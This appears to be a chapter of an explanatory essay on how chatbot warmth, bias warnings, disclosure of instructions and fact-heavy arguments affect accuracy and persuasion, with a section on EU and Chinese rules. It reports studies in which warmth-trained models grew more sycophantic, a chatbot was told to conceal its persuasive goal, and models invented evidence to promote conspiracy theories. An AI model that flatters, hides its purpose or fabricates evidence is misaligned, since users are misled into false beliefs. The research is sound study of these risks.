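Yazan's warm chatbot gave the same answers as the neutral one in a friendlier style, but training a model to be warm may also change its answers. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, including GPT-4o, on real conversations in which they had rewritten the model's replies to sound warmer. The instructions for rewriting were to preserve the meaning and the facts.

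The warm models' error rate on questions with verifiable answers was 7.43 percentage points higher on average than the original models'. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question, and to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. The Oxford Internet Institute's page about the study (2026) gives the example of a user asking whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models answer that it's a hoax, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response".

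Training a model on anything can damage it, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models kept most of their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, rather than training it to be, had a weaker and less consistent effect. The five models are now old, and companies may have better ways of making a model friendly, so the size of the effect probably won't carry over to current products.

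This experiment measured the models' answers, not people's reactions to them. The evidence that warmth makes a chatbot less accurate is considerably stronger than the evidence that it makes people less critical, but the two effects would add up. Suppose a chatbot gets 20 answers in 100 wrong and its users accept 60% of the wrong ones, so they end up with 12 false beliefs. If training for warmth raises the errors to 27, they end up with about 16. If the friendly tone also persuades them to accept 70% of the wrong answers, they end up with about 19.

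More than half of that increase comes from the worse answers, which would mislead people even if tone had no effect on trust. A designer who tests Clara's manner only on a fixed set of answers would therefore miss some of the harm. Conversely, if users of a warm chatbot believe more falsehoods after live conversation than users of a cold one, a researcher can't assume that they have become more gullible, because they may just have heard more falsehoods.

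### Warnings, checks and admissions of doubt

A permanent warning is the easiest remedy to add and seems to be the weakest. Liao and Sundar's icon didn't lower trust by itself, and *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites a randomised trial that found, according to its title, that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail. The same warning appears beside true and false answers, so it can't help anyone tell them apart.

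Even a warning that led users to accept fewer wrong answers might do more harm than good. Suppose the chatbot is right 80 times in 100, and its users accept 90% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. If a warning lowered both figures by 20 percentage points, users would hold 4 fewer false beliefs and 16 fewer true ones per 100 answers. That might be an improvement when the stakes are high, as with drug doses, but hardly for film trivia.

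An optional check gives people information about a particular answer only if they use it. About half of Liao and Sundar's participants used the check when it was a button next to the answer. In Yazan's experiment, where checking meant reading web pages, many people never checked. The people who most need to check an answer already believe it, so they have the least reason to check.

Required checks reach everyone, but they annoy people who only wanted the answer. Designers can also make people think before they see the AI's answer, for instance by asking them to commit to their own first. Researchers call these steps cognitive forcing functions. According to the review in *AI Watchdog* (2026), they reduce automatic acceptance more reliably than explanations do when people make single decisions. But in a 373-person experiment on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, three such steps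 failed to reduce the influence of biased recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy thinking hard.

Asking the AI to explain itself is riskier, because explanations can also increase acceptance of wrong recommendations. The same review describes five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. That may be why a button helped Liao and Sundar's participants, since clicking it is much easier than reading up on ginger and cancer.

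In 2024, Kim and colleagues tested how people respond when a chatbot admits uncertainty in answering medical questions. When the AI began with "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and answered more accurately. The impersonal "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. The word "I", a humanlike cue, seems to have made people more careful. However, Yazan and colleagues note in describing the experiment that people who had the AI still did worse overall than people without it.

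Unlike a fixed warning, an admission of doubt can vary from one answer to the next. Clara could sound confident about taking ibuprofen with paracetamol and hesitant about taking it with kidney disease. This helps only if she hesitates more often when she is wrong. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that the language models of the time systematically failed to express their uncertainty. If Clara hedged on every answer, her readers would probably learn to ignore her doubts.

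## Experiments that reveal a chatbot's bias or purpose

A chatbot can mislead people without getting any facts wrong. If an ibuprofen manufacturer ran Clara's website, the chatbot could give accurate advice about doses and never mention that paracetamol alone might be enough. A reader who assumed Clara was neutral wouldn't think to look for the omission.

If chatbots persuade people partly because machines seem impartial, a chatbot should become less persuasive when people learn that it is biased. Ballot's team measured perceived neutrality only after the debate, which left cause and effect unclear. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing what people believe about the chatbot's neutrality before the conversation and measuring how much it persuades them.

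### A warning about political bias

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) did this with 2,144 Americans. Each held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Participants rated their agreement with the belief from 0 to 4, discussed it with GPT-4.1 for three rounds, and rated it again. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the economists' view without inventing evidence.

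Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw only a waiting screen. Another quarter read that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts. The other half read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, so Republicans read about left-leaning newspapers and universities, and Democrats about right-leaning cable news. Half of them got a stronger version, which added facts about the political donations and statements of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a real photograph of him with Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi.

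Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points among people who got no warning, 0.93 points after the lighter party warning and 0.86 points after the stronger one. The stronger warning therefore reduced persuasion by 28% compared with no warning (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). Among people who had agreed strongly with the belief, 34.4% of those who got no warning gave it up entirely, compared with 22.1% of those who got the stronger warning.

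Both party warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than the general one did. A reader who knows the direction of the bias has a reason to doubt particular arguments, but she can do little with a warning that AI may be biased in some direction or a permanent notice that chatbots make mistakes.

People who read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, based on a language model's comparisons of pairs of transcripts. Tomaino's participants argued less with a machine than with a person, apparently because they saw no point in it, but people seem to find arguing more worthwhile when they think the machine supports their opponents.

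It isn't clear that the warning worked by making ChatGPT seem less neutral, because nobody read that it favoured their own party. Such a warning would have given people just as good a reason to think ChatGPT wasn't neutral. If Republicans who read that ChatGPT leaned right changed their minds as much as people who got no warning, the 28% effect would reflect hostility to the other party rather than a loss of perceived neutrality. The photographs might have provoked such hostility, although the warning worked almost as well without them.

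The experiment also suggests what might happen outside the laboratory, where politicians already accuse AI companies of bias. The chatbot was correcting beliefs that most economists consider mistaken, and people who distrusted it kept more of those beliefs.

### Why the other 72% need not come from the arguments

People who got the stronger warning still changed their minds 72% as much as people who got none. The experiment doesn't support crediting 28% of the persuasion to perceived neutrality and the rest to the arguments.

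Some people probably disbelieved the warning or forgot it. If it convinced half the participants that ChatGPT was biased and had no effect on the others, the average reduction of 0.34 points would mean a reduction of 0.68 points among those it convinced. That is 57% of the original 1.20, twice the share for all participants.

People can also doubt a chatbot's neutrality and still trust it for other reasons. Someone may think, for example, that ChatGPT leans left but gets its statistics right. The researchers also let the model choose its tone and style to be as persuasive as possible, so these could account for part of the remaining effect.

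A third problem is that everyone discussed their belief with the chatbot, so the experiment can't show how many people would have changed their answers anyway. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people who had just endorsed a misconception. Some of these people may have had no firm view and might have chosen the other statement if asked again. The researchers counted anyone who switched statements as no longer agreeing with the misconception at all, which could make a casual change of answer look like a large effect. If 0.20 points of the change in every group arose this way, the conversation itself moved people by 1.00 points without the warning and 0.66 with it, and the warning reduced persuasion by 34% instead of 28%.

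### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

The political warning concerned a bias the chatbot might have picked up in training. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) instead revealed a purpose their chatbot did have. They asked 1,500 British adults for their opinion on one of 60 policies, then had them talk to GPT-5.6, which argued for the policy on behalf of a campaign. It was instructed to use facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade anyone.

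One group got no information about the chatbot. A second group saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge before the chat, and a banner throughout the conversation. The third group saw the same badge, but their card also explained that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and conceal this goal, and it quoted those instructions. The server that ran the chatbot didn't receive participants' group assignments, so the model couldn't adjust its arguments to each group.

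| What participants saw | Average rise in support for the policy (0 to 100) |
| --- | --- |
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| A label identifying the chatbot as AI | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label had almost no effect on persuasion. After adjusting for people's initial opinions, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated the effect at 0.06 points, and an equivalence test ruled out any effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Revealing the chatbot's purpose and instructions reduced persuasion by about half, or 6.83 points, compared with the label alone (95% confidence interval 4.40 to 9.26).

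In standard deviations, this reduction is similar to the one in the political experiment (0.25 and 0.22), though it is much larger than the 28% there as a percentage. The percentages differ mainly because the American participants changed their minds more to begin with. The experiments also used different models, topics and countries, so they don't show that revealing a purpose works better than alleging a bias.

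The disclosure contained several pieces of information, and any of them might have caused the effect. A chatbot that tries to persuade people is less suspicious than one that has also been told to hide it. People who had seen no disclosure already tended to agree that the chatbot had been trying to persuade them, at about 4.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with about 5.2 among those who had seen the instructions. Suspecting a motive during the conversation may have less effect than knowing about it beforehand, or the secrecy may have bothered people.

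The participants also didn't react much as if a friend had betrayed them. They rated the chatbot 5 points colder out of 100 and argued with it more, but they weren't significantly angrier, and average anger stayed below 2 out of 7 in every group. These reactions therefore fit the machine account, in which the chatbot no longer seems neutral, better than the social account, in which people feel betrayed. However, the researchers didn't ask directly about neutrality. They also didn't test a human campaigner, who might lose just as much influence when people read his instructions.

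The result is also a problem for the simplest version of the message-content account, because similar material persuaded people only half as much when they knew the chatbot's purpose. In every group, the chatbot made about two factual claims per message, and automated checking rated between 95% and 96% of them as accurate.

That can be rational. Five true facts in favour of a policy are weaker evidence if someone picked them because they are favourable than if they are a fair sample of what is known. So how the chatbot chose its facts is relevant to what they show, even if the reader can't fault any of them.

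### People who already know it is an AI

After the conversation, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked participants whom they had talked to. In the group without a label, 98% said it was an AI chatbot, as did 99% in each of the other groups. People could probably tell from the polished, fact-filled replies. In the group without a label, 29.5% mistakenly remembered seeing one.

The label therefore changed the beliefs of only about 1 person in 100. Even if finding out had made that person completely immune to persuasion, the average would have fallen by about 0.13 points (1% of 12.6). The experiment is good evidence that adding an AI notice to an obvious chatbot doesn't change its influence, but it can't show whether knowing they are talking to a machine changes how much people are persuaded.

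Studies of labels answer two different questions. A regulator who wants to know what happens when a company adds a notice may compare a labelled chatbot with an unlabelled one. A psychologist who wants to know whether people treat machines and humans differently has to make the groups believe different things, as Boissin's and Ballot's teams did. Finding that a notice has no effect doesn't count against the machine heuristic if everyone was already using it.

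The same problem affects experiments on written text, because readers who see no label may still guess who wrote it. Researchers who use an unlabelled group as a baseline should ask its members who they thought wrote the text. If most guessed correctly, a label would have added little information.

### Persuasion by volume of facts

The strongest case for the message-content account comes from a much larger set of experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They randomly gave the model one of eight sets of instructions. One was to be as persuasive as possible, and the others specified a technique, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values or supplying facts and evidence.

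Supplying facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.60 points out of 100, 27% more than the 8.34 points for the basic instruction. Deep canvassing, in which a campaigner listens sympathetically and exchanges personal experiences, did worse than the basic instruction, although one would expect it to do well if people were mainly responding to the chatbot as a social partner. Adapting the message to the individual added less than half a point on average.

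The models also tended to be more persuasive when they made more checkable claims in a conversation. Across the eight techniques, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive features they tested would make 22.1 claims per conversation instead of the average 5.6, and would move opinions by 15.9 points instead of 9.4. At 0.30 points each, the 16.5 extra claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 extra points.

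However, the researchers varied the instructions, not the number of claims alone. Telling a model to provide evidence may also make it sound more confident or better organised, and people could take a large number of facts as a sign of expertise.

An argument can also depend on testimony for its premises. Suppose Clara tells the reader that, in a trial with 900 patients, the two tablets together relieved pain better than either did alone. The reader may reason sensibly from the trial to the conclusion, but she has only Clara's word that the trial took place. The more a chatbot persuades with facts that people don't know, the more its success depends on their trusting it about each one.

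This trust need not involve any special view of machines. People generally accept specific, plausible statements from strangers too, which would explain why believing a chatbot is human often makes little difference. This explanation also fits Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results, since their chatbot used the same fact-heavy instructions and lost half its influence when people had a reason to be suspicious.

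The factual claims in Hackenburg's experiments weren't always true. When the researchers instructed the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. A model may exaggerate or make things up when it needs more evidence than it has. The newer model in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment made nearly three times as many claims per message as the average in Hackenburg's, and about 96% of them were accurate, so the trade-off between supplying more facts and being accurate may have weakened.

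Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that inaccurate claims made a model more persuasive, once they accounted for the total number of claims it made. They also told one model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. But this was a weak test, because the share of its claims that were inaccurate rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

### Chatbots that promote conspiracy theories

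Costello's earlier chatbot talked people out of conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could also talk people into them. The 3,996 American participants each named a theory they were unsure about and rated its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100. A chatbot then argued for or against it. Another AI system fact-checked the theories from the first three experiments and rated about 91% of them false.

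In the first two experiments, GPT-4o was allowed to invent evidence. One used a version with its safeguards removed, and the other used the standard version. A third experiment also used the standard version but required it to make only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it promoted the theory | Change in belief when it opposed the theory | False claims when it promoted the theory |
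| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, with accuracy required | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

Without the accuracy requirement, the chatbot was about as persuasive when it argued for the theories as when it argued against them. Participants couldn't check its claims during the conversation, and the invented ones evidently persuaded them as real ones would. Even if a message persuades mostly through its content, people may still come to believe something false.

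Participants even rated the misleading chatbot slightly higher. In the first experiment, they thought its arguments were stronger (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5) and found more new information in them. Their general trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after talking to the chatbot that promoted the theory, and by 0.37 after talking to the one that opposed it. This gap is small, and it wasn't statistically significant in the second experiment. It may be another effect of agreement, since participants already found the theories partly credible and the misleading chatbot argued for them.

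Participants rated both chatbots as about equally biased, near the middle of the scale, even though each had argued for one side throughout and one had made up some of its evidence. Cheng's participants similarly described flattering chatbots as objective. People therefore seem to be poor judges of whether a chatbot is neutral, which makes the appearance of neutrality useful to anyone who wants to mislead them.

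The accuracy requirement cut the effect of promoting conspiracy theories on belief by almost two thirds, but had little effect on how well the model argued against them. In 14.8% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and it often argued against the theory instead. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, so it must have risen by nearly 8 points in the rest to produce the overall average rise of 4.6 (0.852 × 7.8 − 0.148 × 14.4 is about 4.5). Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to the model's refusals, but weaker arguments seem to have mattered at least as much, since the effect fell from about 12 points to 8 even where the model did promote the theory.

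Those 8 points also show the limits of checking facts one at a time. A chatbot can mention a real government cover-up from the 1960s, then a real gap in an official report, and let the reader draw the wrong conclusion, even though each claim would pass a fact-check.

Hackenburg's results seemed to show that false claims add nothing to persuasion, but in this experiment removing them made the chatbot less persuasive. The difference is probably due to the topics. Both sides of a debate about taxes have plenty of true things to say, so a model gains little by inventing facts. Someone arguing that the moon landings were fake soon runs out of true things to say, so false claims help more.

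In a fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues allowed four leading models of the time to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points. A developer can evidently build the accuracy requirement into a model, so that it doesn't depend on the good intentions of whoever runs the chatbot.

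In the first experiment, a second conversation that corrected the false claims reversed their effect, lowering belief by 19.2 points to below where it had started. Participants in the fourth experiment were also more cautious in public than in private. Conversations against a theory greatly reduced the number who said they would post in its favour, while conversations promoting it raised that number only slightly or not at all.

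Requiring accuracy has an advantage over revealing a chatbot's purpose, because it reduced the misleading chatbot's effect much more than the truthful one's. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure halved the effect of claims that were nearly all accurate. If a health service used a chatbot to correct myths about vaccines, disclosing that purpose might reduce the chatbot's effect just as much.

### Rules on disclosure

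Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) summarises its main duties. Companies that provide chatbots must design them to tell people they are interacting with an AI. They must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, a duty that has covered older systems since 2 December. Organisations that use AI must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest if no human has reviewed it.

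The duty to inform users concerns the source label, which the experiments suggest will hardly change how much people believe an ordinary chatbot. Even without a label, almost everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study knew what they were talking to. The law partly allows for this, because the duty doesn't apply where the use of AI is obvious, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Another firm, William Fry, reports that the Commission's guidelines interpret this exception narrowly.

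The duty could matter more where people might mistake a chatbot for a human, such as in a social media thread. If Ballot's result is right, a chatbot that passes for a person can be more persuasive than one people recognise as an AI. Labels on written articles have made them seem less accurate but no less persuasive. People may still have a right to know what they are dealing with, even if knowing doesn't change their minds.

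People can't learn from an AI notice whether a chatbot is meant to persuade them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from a separate EU regulation that requires advertisers to identify political advertisements and name their sponsors. That regulation doesn't govern chatbots, but a similar rule for them would cover the information that halved persuasion in the experiment.

Such a rule would depend on what the company chose to admit. The participants read the chatbot's actual instructions, including the order to hide its goal, and few companies would volunteer such damaging information. Clara's owner might write that she is there "to help you make informed choices about pain relief". Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit. They also acknowledge that people may stop paying attention to disclosures they see often.

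### Rules on humanlike chatbots

China regulates humanlike design more directly. Its interim measures on "anthropomorphic" AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). The measures cover services, such as AI companions, that imitate human personality and communication to provide continuing emotional interaction.

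The law firm Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the rules' main requirements. Providers must tell users that they are not talking to a real person. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must remind them that the content is AI-generated and, after every two hours of continuous use, tell them how long they have been using the service. Providers may not offer virtual partners or family members to minors.

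The reminders are meant to counter the impression that the chatbot is a person, but they will have little effect on belief if people's social responses are mindless, as Nass and Moon thought. A pop-up might still limit someone's use of the service by interrupting a long conversation, even if it doesn't change how they see the chatbot.

The measures also ban providers from catering excessively to users, from making them emotionally dependent, and from manipulating their emotions to lead them into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. The experiments give more reason to expect these bans to work, if providers obey them. Kirk's relationship-seeking chatbots slightly increased reliance, and Cheng's flattering chatbots, whatever their tone, left people less willing to make amends. A ban on excessive agreement would therefore affect what a chatbot tells people as well as how human it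 seems.

Most everyday AI testimony falls outside these rules, however. According to Latham & Watkins, the measures exclude services that don't involve continuing emotional interaction, such as question-answering, work assistants and customer service. But Economic Information Daily lists customer service among the uses of humanlike AI, so the boundary may be less clear. Clara would probably be exempt if she only answered questions about medicines, even if she flattered every reader.

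New York and California have also passed laws on artificial intimacy. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares them with the draft of China's measures and concludes that the American approach treats AI as a neutral tool. Under this approach, people decide what kind of relationship they want with a chatbot, and the law intervenes only to prevent extreme harm such as suicide and self-harm. These laws could protect people in a crisis, but there is little reason to expect them to change which answers people believe.
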